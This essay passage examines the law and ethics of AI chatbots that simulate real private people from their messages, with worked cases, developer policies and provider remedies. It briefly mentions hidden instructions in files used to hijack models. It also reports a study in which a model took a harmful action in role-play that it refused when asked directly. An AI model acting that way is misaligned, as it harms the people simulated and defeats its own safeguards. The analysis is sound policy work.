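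Lawmakers drew this line in response to cloned singers, fake advertisements and sexual deepfakes, in which the likeness causes most of the harm. People also tend to treat a video as evidence that something happened, while they know that anyone can type a sentence and put a name under it. That difference is shrinking for private messages, since an ordinary chat has no face or voice to check. In the experiments with private archives, even friends often mistook a model's messages for the real person's.

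Removal procedures also work better for recordings than for simulations. The NO FAKES Act refers to digital fingerprints, codes that let a platform recognize copies of a particular file. A simulation generates a new reply each time, so there may be no file to match. A platform would have to remove the simulation itself, which it can do only if it hosts the simulation.

Lawmakers have good reason to be careful about extending likeness rights to text, because a rule against writing in another person's manner could threaten novels, memoirs and satire, and a powerful person could use it to silence critics. But they could protect Anna with a much narrower rule. It could cover public interactive systems that answer in the name of a real private individual and draw on that person's private messages without consent. It would not affect a novelist who based a character on an ex or someone who parodied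 a senator. It would also not cover Daniel's private month, and enforcing a rule that did would require someone to look into his conversations at home.

The table applies the law as it stood in early December 2026 to Anna's text-only simulation.

| System | Private use | Sharing online | Provider's liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Probably exempt from data protection law; a Civil Code privacy claim is possible but uncertain | Data protection law probably applies; Anna can also claim for privacy and reputation; the virtual-human draft would not cover text | Higher if the company organizes or promotes simulations of real people; the companion rules cover text but mainly protect users |
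| European Union | Probably exempt from the GDPR as a household activity | The GDPR applies to Daniel, including to sensitive guesses; Denmark's bill would not cover text | The company has its own GDPR duties even if Daniel is exempt, but how much it must do before Anna complains is unsettled |
| United States | Almost no claim without threats, harassment or similar conduct | Defamation and, in some states, private facts or false light; the NO FAKES Act would not cover text | Unsettled for replies that the company's model wrote; a site that only hosts Daniel's files is probably protected |

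## What an AI assistant owes the person it is asked to play

The law gives Anna very little protection while Daniel is alone at home talking to a simulation of her. Her protection depends mostly on how the chatbot responds when he asks it to answer as her.

Developers train assistants to act on the instructions of principals, who are usually the company that made the model, the business that built the app and the person using it. Daniel is a principal and Anna is not, although she bears much of the risk. The simulation could reveal her medication or invent an affair, and she cannot interrupt the conversation to object.

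### What developers' rules cover

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 27, 2025 version ranks OpenAI's own rules highest, followed by instructions from developers and then from users. Text inside an uploaded file has no authority unless one of these three grants it. If Anna once wrote "please don't show this to anyone", a model that finds the message in Daniel's upload does not have to obey it. This precaution is sensible because attackers hide instructions in files and web pages to hijack models. But OpenAI also tells its models to treat such text as information, and Anna's request for secrecy is a good reason to be careful with what she wrote.

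No user or developer can override OpenAI's privacy rule, under which a model "must not respond to requests for private or sensitive information about people". Its examples involve looking up information. A model may give out a mayor's office phone number but not her personal cell number, and it should refuse to compile the home addresses of a company's employees. Daniel supplies the messages himself, so the model does not need to look anything up.

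Under a separate rule, a model may translate, summarize or reformat private information that the user supplies, for example by turning an alumni directory into a table of names and phone numbers. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the information, so reworking it adds little risk. OpenAI also tells the model to assume that the user has the right to provide the file, partly because the model often cannot tell. Under that assumption, Daniel has the right to upload the file.

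When the material is sensitive, the same rule helps Anna by limiting the model to what the user provided, so it should not "create or infer missing parts". A summary of Anna's messages stays within this limit, but a new message in which she explains why she started taking antidepressants probably does not.

OpenAI also has usage policies that bind the user and forbid attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". Read literally, this would rule out most simulations of an ex built from private chats. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* reproduces more of the text, with bans on classifying people by their behavior or traits, including by "inferring sensitive attributes", and on using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The second ban would cover a fake screenshot better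 than a private conversation, because in the conversation Daniel knows that Anna is not really answering. Its examples of a likeness are a realistic image or voice, and it is unclear whether a writing style counts.

OpenAI announced updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe are mostly about teenagers and do not mention imitating real people. One of them, on how models should handle false or unsupported premises, could still matter if Daniel asks the simulated Anna "Why did you cheat on me?", because her messages may not show that she cheated.

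Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, does more to recognize people in Anna's position. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. Under the constitution, Claude should weigh privacy, among other values, and consider whether the people who might be harmed have consented. An assistant that follows this approach can take Daniel's side and still owe Anna something more limited, such as not exposing her secrets or inventing confessions for her. But Claude has to balance these considerations, and could do so differently from one conversation to the next.

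The companies' rules on impersonation mostly target deception. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids using Claude to convince people that they are talking to a human. That would cover a fake message from Anna to her mother, but not Daniel's private conversations, which deceive nobody. Character.AI, where users publish chatbots for others to talk to, also bans impersonation.

Written rules are an imperfect guide to how an assistant would treat Daniel, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. No published test appears to measure how assistants respond when users ask them to play a real private person. The closest evidence is the money-request test by Shi and colleagues, which suggests that a model may refuse an obviously harmful request but take the same harmful action unprompted in a role-play.

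A better test would give several assistants the same chat file and change one detail at a time, such as whether the user wants practice or facts. It would count both the harmless rehearsals they refused and the private questions they answered.

### Danaher and Nyholm's conditions without consent

Danaher and Nyholm's principle for digital duplicates is more specific than the developers' rules, but its first condition is informed consent. They think Anna should know who is copying her and why, be able to try the duplicate before others see it, and be free to withdraw at any time. Daniel's simulation meets none of these requirements. That alone does not make it wrong. Danaher and Nyholm suggest that permissibility can be a matter of degree, so how well the simulation meets the other four conditions also matters.

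The next condition is that the duplicate has some positive value. Danaher and Nyholm make this condition easy to meet, mainly to exclude uses such as tormenting or manipulating people, and Daniel's comfort would be enough. Kozlovski and Makhortykh suspect that the condition is too weak because it ignores harms such as AI's environmental impact. In Anna's case, another problem is that Daniel can get all the benefit while she bears the risk.

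The transparency condition requires that people who interact with the duplicate know what it is. Daniel knows, so his private conversations satisfy this condition. Under the full principle, Anna would find out about the simulation when Daniel asked for her consent. If he doesn't ask, none of the other conditions, including transparency, requires anyone to tell her.

Danaher and Nyholm expect the condition on reducing risks to be the hardest to meet, because digital copies are easy to share and hard to destroy. They would normally place the burden on whoever has the most control over the duplicate's effects. Daniel would bear it for a file on his laptop, while the hosting company may bear it for a chatbot on a public website.

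The last condition excludes occasions that call for the real person. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of someone too busy to talk to their spouse in the evening who sends a duplicate instead. The condition matters more when the simulated person has not consented. Only Anna can forgive Daniel or tell him whether she was unfaithful, so a simulation should not appear to do either. If he only wants to practice an apology, he does not need the real Anna until he delivers it.

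Danaher and Nyholm consider the objection that if someone may paint a picture of their boss and throw darts at it in their bedroom, they may also insult a simulated boss. They reply that a duplicate is hard to keep private and requires more personal data than a painting. This reply is convincing for a simulation built from years of messages, but much weaker for one built from a three-sentence description, which may use less information about the boss than the painting does.

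Researchers disagree about how much should depend on consent. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, takes a strict position in sciencenews.dk's *Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan*: "you should always have consent before making a personalised language model". He adds that there is no consensus on the ethics of going ahead without it. *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026), which Nyholm and Porsdam Mann co-wrote, recommends judging each use by its potential harm and whether that harm is proportionate. It treats permission to use information as one of several values, and the weight of permission can vary with the setting.

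The flexible approach suits private rehearsal better, particularly for survivors of abuse. Its disadvantage is that, in a private conversation, the assistant has to weigh the harms itself.

### Five requests

Besides playing the person or refusing, an assistant can offer a generic character to practice with, such as an impatient manager or a former partner. It can also play the real person but decline to guess at undisclosed traits. OpenAI already prefers partial help in other situations. For example, if a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the model should refuse to help with the forgery but offer to help with the claim.

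The table applies these options to five requests. The recommendations in the last column are judgments about typical cases, and they could change if the details in any other column changed.

| Request | Source material | Sensitivity | Duration | Audience | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearse asking a manager for shorter hours | The user's description | Low | One evening | The user | Full help |
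| Practice confronting an abusive former partner | Memories and some of his messages | High | A few sessions | The user, perhaps a therapist | Full help |
| Talk to a simulated ex every night | Two years of intimate chats | High | No planned end | The user | Generic practice partner |
| Ask a simulated coworker whether she is pregnant | Work chats | High | One question | The user, perhaps the team | Help without guesses about undisclosed traits |
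| Publish a bot of a neighbor | His posts in a local group | Unpredictable | Until someone removes it | Anyone | Refusal |

### The manager

Rosa wants to work fewer hours because her father has had a stroke. She describes her manager as impatient and fond of numbers, so the assistant plays him by interrupting her and asking who will cover Fridays. The assistant has to invent his objections, but this does him little harm because Rosa wants to practice her answers, not learn facts about him. Running the conversation twice, with a receptive manager and a hostile one, would help. The simulations in the Stanford study exaggerated people's reactions to different situations, so a single performance could leave Rosa too confident or too afraid to ask.

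Rosa's request is different if she uploads her manager's emails and asks which of his insecurities she could exploit. OpenAI has a rule against this kind of targeting in politics. Its models should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, though they may draft a persuasive letter that does not target him personally. Exploiting someone's insecurities seems no fairer when the goal is a Friday off. The assistant can still help Rosa prepare figures for a manager who likes figures, because that is ordinary persuasion.

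### The abusive former partner

A survivor of abuse cannot safely ask her former partner for consent, so the assistant can play him based on her description and the messages she chooses to share. She may want to hear his usual phrases so that she can practice not giving in to them, or she may find an unnamed angry man easier to face. The assistant should let her choose, and drop the role as soon as she asks.

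When a user asks an assistant to play her abusive partner so she can practice leaving him, the assistant cannot check whether she is telling the truth, and an abuser could tell the same story with the roles reversed. But it does not have to decide whom to believe if its help would be fairly safe either way. Practicing how to say "I'm not coming back" to someone who shouts is of little use to a stalker, but a prediction of where the other person will be on Saturday is much more useful to him, so the assistant needs a clearer reason before making one.

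The greatest risk may be to the survivor. If the simulated man backs down after ten minutes, she might conclude that the real man would too. An assistant that learns she plans to meet him should stop playing him, explain that his simulated reaction is not evidence of what he will do, and help her think about her safety.

### The nightly ex

Daniel's private conversations with the simulated Anna are harder to judge. He gets some comfort from them, and nobody else sees the replies. But the simulation relies on messages Anna wrote in confidence, and every night it continues a relationship she may have chosen to end.

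An assistant could instead play an unnamed former partner, without using Anna's messages, and let Daniel say what he never said to her. The trial of the breakup chatbot overit suggests that this could still help him. He would lose Anna's jokes and spelling, and those may be exactly what he wanted. An assistant could also reasonably play Anna in one farewell conversation based on his own description of her, which would be easier to justify.

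OpenAI forbids its models to engage users in relationships that undermine their desire or capacity for relationships with people. It wrote this rule for people who become attached to the assistant, but a simulated ex could do the same harm. OpenAI also said in 2025 that it was exploring ways to allow erotica for adults while "drawing a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. New sexual messages in Anna's voice cross that line, even without a picture of her. If Daniel shows warning signs of monitoring Anna, such as asking where she goes, the assistant should stop playing her altogether.

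### The pregnancy question

Victor has noticed that his coworker Marta no longer drinks coffee and has moved two morning meetings. He uploads their work chats, asks the assistant to play her, and types "Are you pregnant?"

Any answer the assistant gives as Marta causes a problem. A "yes" may reveal her secret or start a false rumor, and a "no" is also a claim about her health that Victor may repeat. If the simulated Marta declines to discuss it, he will probably take this as a yes. The assistant therefore has to leave the role and explain that it will not guess about her health. It can then return to the role if Victor also wants to practice giving her feedback on a report.

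The assistant also has to respond this way whatever the chats suggest. If it answered "no" in character when it found no sign of a pregnancy and left the role only when it found one, Victor could learn the answer from the refusal. OpenAI already says a model should refuse to tell a user whether its hidden instructions contain a particular word, because either a yes or a no could reveal something. Marta's health deserves at least as much protection as a developer's hidden instructions.

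The assistant can still repeat what Marta has openly told Victor. If she announced a pregnancy in the uploaded chat, it can point him to the message, which he could have found himself. If Victor has a good reason to ask, such as arranging cover for absent staff, the assistant can help him write a plan that works no matter who is away or why.

### The neighbor

In the last case, the user wants to make a public chatbot of Mr. Hale, who lives across the street and often complains about parking, so the other residents can laugh at it. The source material is fairly harmless, but the user cannot foresee what visitors will ask. These visitors know where Hale lives, and they might ask when he goes on vacation or what he thinks of the family next door.

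The assistant should refuse to build this bot. Labeling it as AI would not make the mockery less personal. The assistant could offer to write a sketch about an invented neighbor who shares no identifying details with Hale, or to help the user write to Hale about the parking. The case for satire would be stronger if the target were a town councillor and the jokes concerned how she voted.

Hale might like the idea and agree to it. The assistant would know of his consent only from the user, so whoever hosts the bot should check with Hale before publishing the bot.

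### The case against restriction

OpenAI's own principles contain much of the case against these limits. The company wants to give users as much freedom as is safe and feasible, and tells its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. It also tells them not to question users about their intentions in order to decide whether to help. Daniel is an adult, and he probably knows better than a chatbot whether a conversation makes him feel better or worse.

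A limit can fairly be called paternalistic when it protects only the user. Refusing to guess whether Marta is pregnant protects Marta, so it isn't paternalistic even if it annoys Victor. The limits on Daniel's nightly conversations protect both Daniel and Anna, but they are justified mainly by Anna's interest in what he does with her messages. If he used only his own memories and didn't ask about her secrets, most of that justification would disappear, and the assistant could reasonably mention its concern about his well-being and then let him decide.

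Restrictions can also hurt people who have good reasons to rehearse a conversation. Practice may help an employee, who has less power than a manager, or a survivor who may never have been able to finish a sentence in an argument with her abuser. An assistant that refused to play any real individual would fail them without preventing much harm, because users could leave out the name. The assistant would do better to consider what the user wants to find out and who will see the replies.

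Another objection is that anyone can download an open model and run it at home, where no company can refuse the request. Shi and colleagues showed that even a small model can imitate people convincingly, so a refusal is unlikely to stop a determined user.

However, many users are not determined, and small obstacles can put them off. Some people paid for help to install Ex.skill, and others may have given up. A public bot also needs a host, and each host can decide whether to accept it. A company remains responsible for what its model writes, even if the user could have got something similar elsewhere.

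The objection is more persuasive as a warning against refusing too much. A model running on Daniel's laptop would keep Anna's messages off the company's servers, which is better for her. But it might answer any question about her health, and nobody would notice if he began planning to wait outside her gym. Offering people like Daniel a useful alternative, such as a generic practice partner, gives them less reason to switch to a local model.

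### What providers and skill registries can do

Even if the assistant replies well, Daniel's upload stays on the provider's servers and Anna has nobody to complain to. Tech Policy Press' *Digital twins demand a new social contract* argues that conditions like Danaher and Nyholm's must be supported by enforceable legal rights and suitable data systems. Providers could build some of those systems without waiting for new laws.

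When a user asks a model to play a real person from an uploaded archive, the provider could start by excluding the file from training and deleting it when the session ends. This would help Anna even if she never learned about the simulation. Daniel would have to upload the messages again each night, a minor nuisance that would grow if the rehearsals became a habit. The provider would need an exception for conversations that contain serious threats, since Anna or the police might later need them as evidence.

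People without an account also need a way to complain. For a public bot this is fairly simple, because Hale can send a link and the provider can examine the bot without reading anyone's private conversations. If Anna complains about a private simulation, the provider also has to protect Daniel's privacy. It could ask her for specific evidence, such as a screenshot that Daniel sent to a friend, then look for that exchange and delete the simulation if her complaint is justified. It would not need to show her anything else he wrote. OpenAI already lists responding to reports of unauthorized content among the precautions it may take outside the Model Spec.

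Providers could also keep a register of people who do not want anyone to simulate them. Anna could submit her phone number, and the provider could check uploaded chats for it. But an abusive man could register too, and so prevent his former partner from rehearsing what she wants to say to him. Applying the register only to bots that users publish would be safer.

Removal often comes late. In October 2024, a Google alert led Drew Crecente to a Character.AI chatbot with the name and yearbook photo of his daughter Jennifer, whose ex-boyfriend had murdered her in 2006. Character.AI deleted the bot after the family complained, but strangers had already been able to talk to it. Families would have fewer such bots to find and report if hosts checked whether a named private person had agreed before publishing a bot of them.

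The host should remove any searchable store of messages and any fine-tuned model along with the public page. Otherwise the builder could put the same simulation back online under another name within minutes.

Skill registries can act before anyone uploads a message, and ClawHub's page for *my skill* shows that they can already detect some of the risks to the person simulated. The tool analyzes someone's personality from private chats and writes replies in their style. None of the 65 antivirus products that checked it found malware, but a separate scan with Nvidia software found that its template makes the model assume the person has a dark side and list at least three "evil tendencies", even without evidence. The scan also flagged the tool for suggesting ways to get the person's attention by exploiting their sore points, and for imitation features that could help with fraud.

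ClawHub responded by advising people who install the tool to use it only with consent, treat the results as speculative, and not use them for harassment or impersonation. This leaves the decision to the user, who may have downloaded the tool for those purposes.

A registry could instead refuse to list the tool until its developer removed the compulsory accusations and the advice on exploiting sore points. It could also require tools that simulate private people to ask about consent during setup, leave out messages from third parties by default, and block guesses about health or sexuality. Users could still lie about consent, and developers could publish the original version elsewhere. But many users probably keep the default settings, so safer defaults would protect some people whose exes or coworkers simulate them without thinking to ask for their consent.
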